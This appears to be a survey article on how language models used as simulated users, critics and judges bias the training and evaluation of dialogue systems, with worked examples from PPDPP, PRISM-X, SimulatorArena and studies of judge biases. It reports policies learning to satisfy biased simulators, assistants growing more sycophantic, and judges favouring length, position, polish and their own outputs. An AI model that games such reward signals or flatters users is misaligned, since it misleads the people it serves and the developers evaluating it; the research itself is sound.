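# Language Models as Simulated Users and Raters: How Their Preferences Bias the Training and Evaluation of Dialogue Systems

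## Dialogue policies and the language models that train and score them

A dialogue system is a program that converses with a person in ordinary language. Some do errands, such as booking a train. Others try to bring the person to an outcome, such as an agreed price, a donation, or some relief from distress. Many now run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever they receive. A language model can write a fluent reply to almost anything, but the system also needs a way to choose what kind of reply would help at this point in the conversation. Researchers call the rule that makes this choice a dialogue policy. The policy picks a strategy, a labelled type of move (ask a question, make a counter-offer, reassure), and the language model puts it into words.

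A dialogue policy can learn by trying strategies in many conversations and seeing which ones work. Because using people for this is slow and expensive, developers use language models instead. One model, the simulated user, plays the human side of the conversation. Another, the rater, scores the conversation, and is called a critic when its score serves as the training signal. These models have preference biases, meaning that their choices or ratings differ systematically from those of the people they replace, in ways that differences in quality do not explain. A policy trained with biased models may learn to score well with them without doing any better with people. Whether simulated feedback can replace human judgement depends a good deal on where in the training process each model is used.

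### A conversation as a decision process

Training methods treat a conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of repeated choices in which each choice affects what comes next. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert applied it to dialogue in 1997. Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) define its parts in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*. The state is the conversation so far, together with the strategies the system has used. The action is the system's next strategy, chosen from a fixed list. The transition is the step to the next state, which adds the system's utterance and the user's reply. The reward is a number for how well the conversation is going, such as the likelihood that the user will donate.

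The rules of a board game determine the position after a move, but people can answer the same remark in many ways. Yu and colleagues therefore treat the transition from one dialogue state to the next as a draw from a large, unknown distribution of possible replies.

The policy, written π(a | s), gives each action *a* a probability in each state *s*. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities by trial and error. It uses numerical rewards rather than labels for the right strategy at each turn, and the important reward often comes only at the end of the conversation. Actions that preceded high rewards become more likely. The objective is the expected total reward over the whole conversation, so a question that brings no reward by itself can still be worth asking if it makes a later suggestion more useful. A system that imitates transcripts of counsellors learns what counsellors usually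 do next, whereas a system trained on reward learns whatever raises the reward, including any bias in it.

### The three standard tasks

Three collections of human conversations supply most of the test cases for the planners described here.

CraigslistBargain covers price negotiation. A buyer and a seller haggle over an item on sale, each with a target price, and the dialogue system usually plays the buyer. Its list of 11 strategies includes asking a question, proposing a counter price and disagreeing with a proposal. The usual score is the sale-to-list ratio, which measures how far the price moved from the seller's target towards the buyer's:

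(deal price − seller's target) ÷ (buyer's target − seller's target)

If a seller wants $150, the buyer wants to pay $135, and they settle at $137.50, the ratio is 12.5 ÷ 15, or 0.83. If they don't reach a deal, the ratio is 0.

PersuasionForGood contains 300 annotated dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. ESConv contains 1,300 emotional support cases, each with a problem type, an emotion and a short description of the situation. Its eight strategies are questions, self-disclosure, affirmation and reassurance, suggestions, reflection of feelings, information, restatement or paraphrasing, and a category for everything else, such as small talk.

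A price is easier to read off a transcript than relief from distress, which is a state of mind. The tasks also differ in what a human test can establish. Yu and colleagues point out that volunteers in a charity conversation can really decide whether to give, while volunteers for the other two tasks must pretend to want a second-hand mattress or to have a problem at work.

### Three jobs for a language model

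A language model can do three jobs in this process. As the system, it receives the chosen strategy and writes the next utterance. As the simulated user, it receives a role description and the conversation so far, and writes the reply. As the critic, it receives the transcript and answers a question about progress. Papers often use "user simulator" loosely, sometimes for a model that only assigns scores.

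The simulated user's reply affects both the policy's next choice and the critic's score. Together with the policy's action, the reply determines the state from which the policy chooses next; *Simulating Before Planning* (2025) describes the user's response as part of the new dialogue state. The reply also enters the transcript that the critic scores, and in emotional support it is nearly all the evidence available. If a simulated patient says it feels comforted after one kind sentence, the policy has no reason to explore the problem further, and the transcript shows that the sentence worked. Even an entirely accurate critic would give that conversation a high score, since the patient does feel better within the transcript. Checking the critic alone therefore cannot reveal that the simulated patient is too easily comforted.

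A bargaining transcript shows the same thing with prices. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) prints a conversation about the $150 mattress in which its buyer asks for a lower price and then refuses three offers in a row. The simulated seller comes down to $145, then $140, holds there once, and finally offers $137.50, which the buyer accepts. The transcript yields a ratio of 0.83, so refusing looks like an excellent strategy against this seller, but the simulation can't show whether a person selling a mattress would have made the last concession or stopped replying.

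*PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalised models with human and simulated users, reports that the models respond differently to simulated users than to people, partly because the two groups converse differently.

### How PPDPP trains a policy

The mattress buyer comes from PPDPP (Plug-and-Play Dialogue Policy Planner). PPDPP's policy is RoBERTa-large, a comparatively small language model that directs a much larger one. Training updates only the small model. In the main experiments, the June 2023 version of ChatGPT serves as the system, the simulated user and the critic.

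The policy first learns by imitation to predict the strategy labels that human annotators gave to each turn of real transcripts. On ESConv, an emotional support dataset, a policy trained only by imitation succeeded in 73% of simulated test conversations, compared with 77% for ChatGPT without a planner. Training then continues with reinforcement learning over 1,000 simulated conversations.

In one of the paper's example conversations, a patient has read an email about cost cuts and expects to lose their job. The program gives this situation to the model that plays the patient, and a therapist's brief to the model that plays the system. The policy reads the patient's opening message and picks the label "reflection of feelings". A lookup table turns the label into an instruction to acknowledge what the patient feels, and the therapist model follows it in one short sentence. The patient model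 receives that sentence without the instruction, and replies.

The critic then receives the conversation and a multiple-choice question about whether the patient's issue has been solved. Each of the four permitted answers has a number.

| Critic's answer | Value |
|---|---|
| The patient feels worse | −1.0 |
| The patient feels the same | −0.5 |
| The patient feels better | 0.5 |
| The patient's issue has been solved | 1.0 |

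The program asks this question ten times, at a setting that makes the answers vary, and averages the scores. With five answers, three of "better" and two of "solved", the average would be (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.0) ÷ 5 = 0.7. Averaging reduces the effect of chance and makes the scale finer. When Deng and colleagues compared the critic's judgments of ESConv conversations with human labels, ten samples gave an F1 score (a measure of agreement, here out of 100) of 93.4, against 88.2 for one sample.

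Whether the conversation continues then depends on the average. For emotional support, the threshold for success is 0.5. The paper's main text counts an average equal to the threshold as success, while its appendix requires a higher average. Under the first rule, ten answers of "feels better" end the session as a success without a single "solved". Below the threshold, the policy receives a reward of −0.1 for the turn and picks another strategy, up to a limit of eight turns. At the end, its reward is the average. In the example, the policy used reflection, then reassurance, then suggestions, and the session ended in three turns. Plain ChatGPT took seven on the same case.

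After each conversation the program updates the policy with the simplest method in reinforcement learning, the policy gradient:

θ ← θ + α Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

θ is the policy's adjustable parameters, and α is the step size. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen strategy aₜ more probable in state sₜ. Rₜ is the sum of the rewards from turn *t* to the end. (The paper prints a minus sign where this standard rule has a plus. It also includes a discount factor of 0.999, which makes little difference over eight turns.) A positive Rₜ makes the strategy more likely in similar states, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the three-turn session ended with a reward of 0.7, Rₜ would be 0.7 for the last strategy, 0.6 for the second and 0.5 for the first.

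Every strategy in a successful conversation gets credit, whether or not it contributed. This noise tends to average out over many conversations, but a consistent bias in the patient's replies or the critic's answers does not, because it pushes each update in the same direction. The penalty of 0.1 per turn also favours whatever brings an early verdict of success.

For negotiation, the setup is the same, but the critic is asked whether the two sides have reached a deal. Each answer scores −1 for no and 1 for yes, and since the threshold is 1.0, all ten answers must be yes for a deal to count. The critic also extracts the price, and the sale-to-list ratio becomes the reward. Reinforcement learning raised the average ratio from 0.23 to 0.34 but lowered the share of conversations that ended in a deal from 66% to 61%. Deng and colleagues expected this drop, since a buyer who pushes harder loses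 some sellers. On ESConv, the success rate rose from 73% to 85%.

These gains were measured in simulation, with the same kind of simulated user and critic that supplied the training signal. Deng and colleagues also had human annotators judge the simulated users' utterances for naturalness and consistency with the role description, and the ChatGPT version compared well even with the original human utterances. But a reply can be fluent and in character and still be one that few real patients would give. In a separate comparison, annotators read 100 sampled dialogues and on the whole favoured PPDPP over three rival methods. However, they only read the dialogues, and no one with a real problem took part in them.

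### GDP-Zero, TRIP and DPDP

GDP-Zero, a dialogue planner by Yu and colleagues, requires no training. Before each reply, it uses Monte Carlo tree search to try out candidate strategies and simulate how the conversation might continue, then chooses the strategy that the search visited most often. A single language model, given different prompts, proposes the strategies, plays both the system and the user, and estimates success. In the charity task, it makes this estimate by simulating the user's answer to a direct request for a donation.

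TRIP, introduced in *Strength Lies in Differences!* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), keeps a trainable planner but gives it more information about the user. A language model infers what the user wants and is likely to do next. The researchers train the policy against 40 simulated users with different personalities and ways of resisting, because they argue that a single simulated user favours some behaviours and under-represents others. In their charity task, the same model acts as both user and critic, since the simulated user reports whether it would donate.

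In *Planning Like Human*, He, Liao and colleagues (2024) present DPDP, which uses a small trained model to choose the strategy when the model's first choice is clearly more probable than its second, and tree search when the two are close. A searched turn can take up to 30 calls to the large language model, compared with three for an ordinary turn. Their critic gives the same four answers as PPDPP's, but "feels better" scores 0.1 instead of 0.5. They report that the critic still misjudged patients' states and ended sessions too early.

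The theory doesn't determine that one changed number, the value of "feels better" relative to "solved". The designers choose it, and their choice affects which strategies score well. All four planners used versions of GPT-3.5, so their success rates apply to models of that period.

### From preference statistics to simulated satisfaction

Simulating users is much older than language models. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang et al., 2026) traces it to statistical models of preference such as the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which estimates from pairwise comparisons how likely a person is to prefer one option to another. Much of the training of today's assistants on human preferences is still based on this model. Later models predicted clicks and purchases. Simulators for recommender systems needed large amounts of user data and worked only for the kind of recommendation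 they were built for. A language model can simulate a user for almost any task from a paragraph of instructions. Because this requires no user data, there is no guarantee that the simulated user is based on observations of the people it represents.

*Unlocking the Potential of User Feedback* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presented UGRO, a method that uses a language model's ratings as the reward for training dialogue systems that handle bookings and similar errands. ChatGPT receives the conversation and a candidate response, writes a short explanation, and gives a satisfaction score from 1 to 5. The smaller model that writes the responses is then trained by reinforcement learning to raise that score, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Hu and colleagues call ChatGPT a user simulator, although it only rates responses.

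With examples in the prompt, ChatGPT's scores matched the human annotations 78% of the time on one dataset and 73% on the other. Hu and colleagues report that about 90% of the samples are rated 3, so a rater that always answered 3 would have matched more often. However, five human annotators compared the finished system with two earlier ones, using 50 responses from each, and gave it slightly higher satisfaction scores (4.25 against 4.07 and 4.09).

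Simulated users have since become hard to avoid. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (2024) offers a planner that works without simulation, but its evaluation consists of simulated conversations in which a language model assesses each turn. The survey by Ni and colleagues describes simulated users that generate training data and test finished systems, and also counts raters as a form of user simulation. *PRISM-X* collects preferences over model responses from people and from simulated users, and compares which traits each group favours.

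## When simulated judgements match human ones

PPDPP's critic agreed closely with human labels of emotional support conversations, which suggests that it can assess a finished transcript much as an annotator would. When developers call a simulated judgement reliable, they usually mean more than this, and they may mean any of three things.

Simulated judgements can match human ones in three ways. First, they can rank systems correctly. If people on the whole prefer one planner to another, simulated users do too, and a developer deciding which to release may need nothing else. Second, they can predict what a particular person prefers, such as which of two replies a given patient would find more helpful. Personalised systems depend on such predictions. Third, they can work as a training signal, so that a policy trained to score well with simulated users and critics also becomes better for people.

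A simulated rater can rank systems correctly even when most of its individual predictions are poor, because the errors can cancel out in an average. A correct ranking may still not be enough for training, because a policy learns from the size of the differences between scores as well as from their order.

### The PRISM-X experiment

*PRISM-X*, from May 2026, tests the ranking of systems and the prediction of individuals on the same material. In 2023 the original PRISM project had collected ratings of language model replies from 1,500 people in 75 countries, along with a profile of each person and a short statement of how they wanted an AI system to behave. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models:

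- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it;
- a pooled model, the same Llama after further training on all the PRISM ratings together;
- a personalised model, trained on the same ratings but with a small set of learned numbers for each user;
- a prompted model, a Llama without the extra training that received a description of the user in its instructions.

Each participant completed four rounds: one on any topic, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote an opening message and saw four replies side by side, without knowing which model wrote which. They then talked to the models for at least two minutes, ranked all four, rated each from 0 to 100, and said what they would pay for a weekly subscription.

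People preferred the two models with extra training, rating the personalised model 5.8 points and the pooled model 4.3 points above the generic one. They rated the prompted model 3.6 points below the generic one. The rankings showed no reliable difference between the personalised and pooled models. Reply length explains part of the result. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57, and the prompted model wrote the shortest replies.

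The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, playing each participant. Its instructions contained the person's demographic details, statement of preferences and description of their own values. In one version, GPT-4o read the real person's four transcripts and ranked the models. In the other, it received only the topic, talked to the four models itself, and then ranked them. The comparison with people covers 1,855 rounds from 497 participants.

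### Right about the models, often wrong about the person

To turn thousands of rankings into one score per model, the researchers fitted a Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to longer lists. Each model *j* receives a worth λⱼ, and

P(*j* is ranked first) = λⱼ ÷ (sum of the worths of all four models)

The human rankings gave worths of 0.31 for the personalised model, 0.30 for the pooled one, 0.22 for the generic one and 0.17 for the prompted one. The worths from GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with the human worths when GPT-4o read the human transcripts, and 0.98 when it held its own conversations.

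Each of these near-perfect correlations is based on only four pairs of numbers. When GPT-4o read the transcripts, it ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, and the correlation was still 0.99. Swapping 0.31 and 0.30 in the human list and correlating the result with the original also gives 0.99. The correlation shows that the simulation separated two better models from two worse ones, but it provides very little evidence about whether the simulation can rank models of similar quality.

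For individual rankings the researchers used Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same order. Suppose a person ranks four models A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and the simulator answers B, A, D, C. Four items make six pairs. The two rankings agree on four of them (AC, AD, BC and BD) and disagree on two (AB and CD), so

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs = (4 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.33

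Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random guessing. The results are easier to read as the share of pairs in the right order, which is (1 + tau) ÷ 2.

| Source of the predicted ranking | Mean tau | Pairs in the right order | Favourite correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | about 56% | 32.3% |
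| The population's order, every time (calculated) | about 0.18 | about 59% | about 31% |
| GPT-4o after reading the person's transcripts | 0.22 | about 61% | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | about 79% | 68.8% |

The bottom row gives a realistic ceiling. It compares the order implied by each participant's 0–100 ratings with the ranking the same person gave in the same round. Even over a few minutes, people are only moderately consistent. Their behaviour is even less consistent with their stated preferences. The model that a participant spoke to first, or talked to most, matched their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time.

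The middle row describes a rule that ignores the individual and always ranks the models in the order personalised, pooled, generic, prompted. Its values follow from the human results, in which, for example, the personalised model beats the prompted one 65% of the time but the pooled one only 51%. GPT-4o was not given this order, so its rankings contain some information. But it barely improved on the rule after reading the transcripts, and its tau was lower than the rule's after its own conversations. GPT-4o's success may therefore depend very little on knowing about the particular person.

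This also explains how the correlation can be 0.98 when tau is 0.11. Most participants had mild preferences among these models, and those preferences differed from person to person. Over 1,855 rounds, GPT-4o's individual mistakes largely cancelled out.

Even when humans make all the judgements, an overall ranking can be a poor guide to individual preferences. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) studied 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between replies from two anonymous models. It compared each user's ranking of models with the overall ranking using Spearman's rho, a correlation between two rank orders that also runs from −1 to 1. With Bradley–Terry scores, the average correlation was 0.04, and individual values ran from −0.55 to 0.75. Some of this spread is measurement error, because one person's votes make a noisy ranking. With Elo scores computed from the same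 votes, users' rankings tended more clearly to follow the overall one.

More information about the person can make simulated ratings more accurate. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026), models predicted the ratings that individual learners gave to feedback on their work. Without examples, many models' predictions correlated with the real ratings at about 0.1. Adding examples of evaluations to the prompt raised the correlation in every case, to 0.48 for the best model.

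More context doesn't always help a model predict human judgements. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) concerns systems that write research reports tailored to individual scientists. Four language models saw the same papers and highlights as the users, along with six worked examples, and tried to predict which outputs the users disliked. Users had liked two-thirds of the test outputs, and no model did better than always guessing "liked".

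### Biases that cancel and biases that people share

Some of GPT-4o's errors in *PRISM-X* came from the order in which it received the models, although its instructions told it to ignore that order. After its own conversations, it ranked the first-listed model best in 44.9% of rounds and the last-listed in 7.2%. People chose the first-listed model 24.1% of the time and the last 28.6%, close to the 25% expected if position had no effect. When GPT-4o read the human transcripts instead, the bias was smaller but still present, at 33.8% for the first-listed model and 15.0% for the last.

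The experiment shuffled the order of the models in every round, so position bias favoured each model equally often. The bias seriously distorted individual rankings but barely affected the overall scores. With a fixed order, it would have given the first model an undeserved win.

Shuffling the replies can't remove a preference for something in their text. The researchers had another language model, GPT-5.4, score the replies for several traits, including sycophancy (excessive agreement and unwarranted flattery) and specificity. People and GPT-4o were both more likely to rank longer, more sycophantic and more specific replies best, and the effects were about the same size for both. Among these traits, they differed only on relationship-seeking, where a model presents itself as a friend rather than a tool. People slightly favoured it, but simulated users did not.

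GPT-4o and the people it simulated both preferred flattery, so this preference is not a bias of the simulator. Training a policy on either source's preferences rewards flattery. The two models with extra training had learned only from human ratings, and they were more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking than the others.

Simulated users also behaved unlike the people they were playing. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-5.4 rated them 3.4 for flattering the assistant, compared with 1.2 for real participants, and 2.3 for writing naturally, compared with 7.3. They repeated details from their profiles and volunteered more about themselves. They often chose safe, familiar subjects such as remote work or universal basic income, while only people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or recent events that GPT-4o had no data on. They resembled one another much more than people did, most of all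 in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real participants varied most.

In response, the assistants were more sycophantic, more specific and much more opinionated with simulated users than with real ones. When a real user became more flattering, the model tended to become more flattering in its next reply, and the user then followed, but the model became less flattering when a simulated user became more so. A developer using this simulation to test whether a model and its users would make each other more flattering would have got the wrong answer.

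Much of the fall in tau from 0.22 to 0.11 probably came from GPT-4o having to judge these unrepresentative conversations. GPT-4o is now an old model and the researchers used a simple role-playing prompt, so the results don't set a limit on what better simulators can do.

### SimulatorArena and the choice of level

A few months earlier, Dou, Galley and colleagues had reached a much more favourable conclusion in *SimulatorArena* (October 2025). They paid 107 crowd workers to use nine assistants either to get help with a maths problem or to write a document such as an email or a blog post. The workers chose problems and topics that interested them and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. They had 909 conversations, which lasted more than 20 minutes on average.

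GPT-4o then played each worker in a new conversation with the same assistant and, in a separate role, rated the result using the same criteria. With basic instructions, the simulated users were wordy and polite. Adding a profile of the worker improved them. The profile could cover what the worker understood, what they wanted in the document, how they wrote, and how they asked for help or reacted to suggestions. A profile of interaction style alone worked best for tutoring, while the full profile worked best for documents.

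Profiles raised the Spearman correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. A simulated tutoring conversation cost about $0.09, compared with $5.33 for a human one. Dou and colleagues concluded that such simulators are a practical alternative to human evaluation.

Those correlations compare averages for 27 groups of conversations, one for each combination of an assistant with a difficulty level or document type. The results of the same experiment differ at other levels of aggregation.

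| Spearman correlation with human ratings | Single conversations | 27 groups | Nine whole assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, interaction-style profile | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Document writing, full profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Ratings of single conversations are hard to predict partly because people disagree. Among pairs of workers who wrote on the same topic with the same assistant, 42% gave ratings more than one point apart. Averaging removes much of this variation, which is why the group figures are higher.

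The low figure for whole assistants in document writing has another cause. Seven of the nine had average human ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so their order was close to arbitrary. The Pearson correlation, which accounts for the size of the differences, was 0.93 for the same data. The simulation easily identified Phi-3 medium, a small Microsoft model that people rated at 5.9, but could not rank the assistants that people liked about equally. In tutoring, where the assistants differed more, even simulated users without a profile produced rankings that correlated with the human ones at 0.90 or better.

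Dou and colleagues then ranked 18 assistants by simulation, with Gemini 2.0 Flash playing the user in the document-writing task. On that task, 17 of the 18 had interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10, so their order is weak evidence that one is better than another.

Both *PRISM-X* and Dou and colleagues' experiment found good agreement on averages and weak agreement on single cases, so much of the apparent conflict between them disappears when they are compared at the same level. For single conversations, Kendall's tau is about 0.26 on both tasks in Dou and colleagues' experiment and 0.11 in *PRISM-X*. These figures are not quite comparable, because *PRISM-X* measures how one person ranks four conversations, while the tutoring and document ratings come from different people working on different things.

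The remaining gap has several plausible causes. The nine assistants ranged from weak to strong, whereas PRISM-X compared close relatives of one model. A rater can also check a maths student's progress, but nobody can check which answer a person ought to prefer on a question about their values. Finally, the profiles came from the conversations the simulator was meant to reproduce, so they contained facts about the session that a developer wouldn't have for a new user. Without a profile, the tutoring tau falls from 0.26 to 0.21, so the profiles account for only part of the gap.

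In both experiments, judging a real conversation was also easier than simulating one. GPT-4o's ratings of the real document-writing conversations correlated with the workers' ratings at 0.89 across the 27 groups, compared with 0.70 for its ratings of simulated ones. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used the same human conversations and found that, at every model size, simulators trained for the task gave ratings closer to the workers' than prompted ones did. Those simulators read what real users had written, so the improvement in judging may not extend to playing the user.

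### Errors that the judge overlooks

A judge that reads only a transcript may also lack information the user has. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that the complaints people make in ordinary chats ("that's not what I asked") contain information that language models fail to recognise.

The researchers had a model revise each faulty reply twice, once with the user's complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. For 2,000 cases, the researchers planted an error in a good answer, such as removing the condition from a database command so that it deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones. A language model then wrote the complaint. Another 1,000 cases, including the complaints, came from real conversations.

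In the real cases, both models resolved more complaints when they could see them. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% when shown the complaint and 70% when not, and the smaller Qwen3-8B resolved 53% and 26%. Yet the judge more often preferred the revisions made without the complaint, by 55% to 33% for Gemini 3 Flash and by 52% to 35% for Qwen3-8B.

This isn't necessarily a mistake, because both revisions may fix the fault and one may be better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked separately at cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the fault and the other did not. In these cases, the judge chose the corrected reply 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. With planted errors, these rates rose to 55% and 81%.

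When the judge compared an original answer with the version containing the planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. But it had trouble when two revisions differed in many ways at once. Revisions made without the complaint contained more changes of style and fewer of substance, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues concluded that the judge was rewarding polish.

They also found that models are worse at judging corrections of errors they have trouble fixing themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it picked the corrected reply 88% of the time if it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and 72% if it had needed the complaint. This is worrying for training because, if the critic resembles the model that writes the replies, its scores will be least dependable on the faults that model most needs help with.

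The experiments don't fully support the paper's title. A language model also decided whether each complaint had been resolved. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators on planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on the real cases (0.24). The most striking figures, 34% and 54%, depend on its verdicts on the real cases. The annotators found the paired revisions too difficult to compare, so there is no human verdict on which was better overall. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a strong judge often misses a real correction, especially when the error is difficult for the judge too.

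The study also left out most matters of taste. Before the comparison, a model discarded about half of the complaints because they applied only to one user, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan. PRISM-X's simulated users failed mainly on differences in taste, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge, which had no profile or role to play, failed on faults that anyone would want corrected. A developer can give a simulated user private facts to complain about, but the complaints will then cover only the problems that the developer thought of.

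### What a training signal needs

Even a critic that always predicted human preferences correctly could train a policy poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows this with a theorem and an experiment. Accuracy measures only whether the better of two replies gets the higher score. Suppose a policy writes two kinds of reply equally often, and a critic scores the better kind 0.51 and the worse kind 0.50. This critic is always right, but the policy gradient weights each update by the reward, so training reinforces both kinds almost equally and the policy hardly changes. A critic that usually scores them 0.9 and 0.1 but sometimes swaps the scores can train the policy faster.

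The paper defines reward variance as the spread of scores over a policy's own outputs. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. A perfectly accurate reward model with low variance produced worse results than less accurate ones. They measured accuracy against a reward they had designated as the truth, so the experiment is about how optimisation works, and no humans judged the trained models.

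A simulated patient that is too easily comforted also produces low reward variance. Nearly every strategy gets the same reward, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

Useful training may not require knowing each individual's preferences, however. PRISM-X's pooled model learned from everyone's ratings without knowing who gave them, and it achieved about three-quarters of the personalised model's gain over the generic one. A signal that accurately reflects people's general preferences can improve a system for most of them. But those ratings came from people, and to find out whether GPT-4o's rankings could have worked as well, the researchers would have had to train a fifth model on them and give it to the participants.

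## Biases of language models as raters

Language models that rank replies, such as GPT-4o, can favor features unrelated to quality. Researchers have most often studied a reply's position in the prompt, its length, and whether the rater wrote it. Counting how often a rater prefers long replies or its own is a poor measure of bias, because good replies are often long and a strong model's replies are often better. A proper test changes one feature and keeps the rest the same.

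### Position bias

Position bias is a preference for a reply because of where it appears in the prompt. The simplest test puts the same reply in both places. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave 50 such pairs to five models from 2024 and 2025, and scored each bias with the same formula:

b = (share of pairs where the rater picks the target) − (share where it picks the other reply)

The test for position bias uses identical replies. A rater that always picks the reply shown first scores 1, and one that always answers "tie" scores 0. None of the five raters scored above 0.04. But the test is easy, because a rater can recognise that the replies are the same and answer "tie". GPT-4o passed it, although in *PRISM-X* it strongly favoured the first-listed model after long conversations.

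A harder test is to swap the order of two different replies and check whether the rater's preference changes. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) did this with summaries of news articles in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. GPT-4 changed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. A rater choosing at random would change its preference half the time, so Llama 2 was mostly choosing by position.

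The usual remedy is to ask the rater to compare the two replies in both orders and average the results. Suppose the rater gives reply A a 0.9 probability of being better when A comes first, and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.65, so A wins. If coming first adds 0.25 and coming second subtracts 0.25, the average removes the bias exactly.

Many commercial models return only a verdict, so Soumik used a cruder rule that kept the verdict if the model gave the same one in both orders and otherwise recorded a tie. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of replies to open-ended questions with human votes, this raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. Only the largest gain, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, was statistically reliable. On LLMBar, where one reply is clearly better and the other only looks good, the rule lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

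Ties explain much of this difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons a tie, while four of the five raters did so only 3–4% of the time. Turning disagreements into ties therefore moved those raters closer to people. Every LLMBar comparison has a right answer, so every tie is a mistake. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because it still picks a winner.

### Length bias

Length bias is a tendency to favor longer text more than its extra content justifies. Researchers isolate it by padding a reply without adding content and asking a rater which version is better. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. As a control, 25 other pairs each contained a full answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length. The full answer is better in those pairs, and all five raters chose it at least 88% of the time.

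The table shows the results for the padded pairs, where a positive score means a preference for the longer text. The combined prompt contains instructions to score five criteria and reason step by step, and it is run with the two texts in both orders.

| Rater | Length score, plain prompt | Length score, combined prompt | Agreement with people, plain | Agreement with people, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
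| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% |

With the plain prompt, three raters favoured length, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude favoured brevity. Claude's score reflects a difference of only six verdicts in 50, which chance could easily produce. The test is also imperfect, because in 16 of the 50 pairs the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. Still, the large positive scores for Llama and Gemini Pro are hard to dismiss, and a developer can't assume that all raters share this preference for length.

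The combined prompt made Claude, Flash and Llama agree more with human votes on MT-Bench, but it also increased the preference for length in four of the five raters. Better agreement with people therefore does not show that a rater's length bias is gone.

Telling a model rater to penalise wordiness may not work well either. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the length of the text, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. People seem to distinguish long replies from wordy ones much more than models do, so a model given this instruction would probably penalise useful detail as well.

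Length-controlled scoring, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts the results instead of the prompt. It fits a statistical model that predicts the rater's verdict from the system that wrote the reply and the difference in length, then calculates how often each system would win if the lengths were equal. None of the nine strategies Soumik compared reduced length bias in every rater. Length control was not among them, so that study doesn't show how well it works. The correction can also take deserved credit away from a reply that is longer because it is more complete, as in the 25 control pairs.

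### Why a high win rate does not prove self-preference

Self-preference is a rater's tendency to favour its own text over equally good text from other sources. Comparing how different raters judge the same texts is a better test of it than counting how often a rater picks its own reply, because the best model in a comparison should usually pick its own reply even if it is unbiased.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, ran this test with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. The models answered 620 clinical questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. For each answer, the researchers calculated

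rank bias = (average rank from the seven other raters) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other models rank it fifth on average, the bias is 3 places. The bias averaged 1.22 places across all eight models, and every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did.

| Model | Own-win rate | Average rank from itself (calculated) | Average rank from the others (calculated) | Rank bias |
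|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

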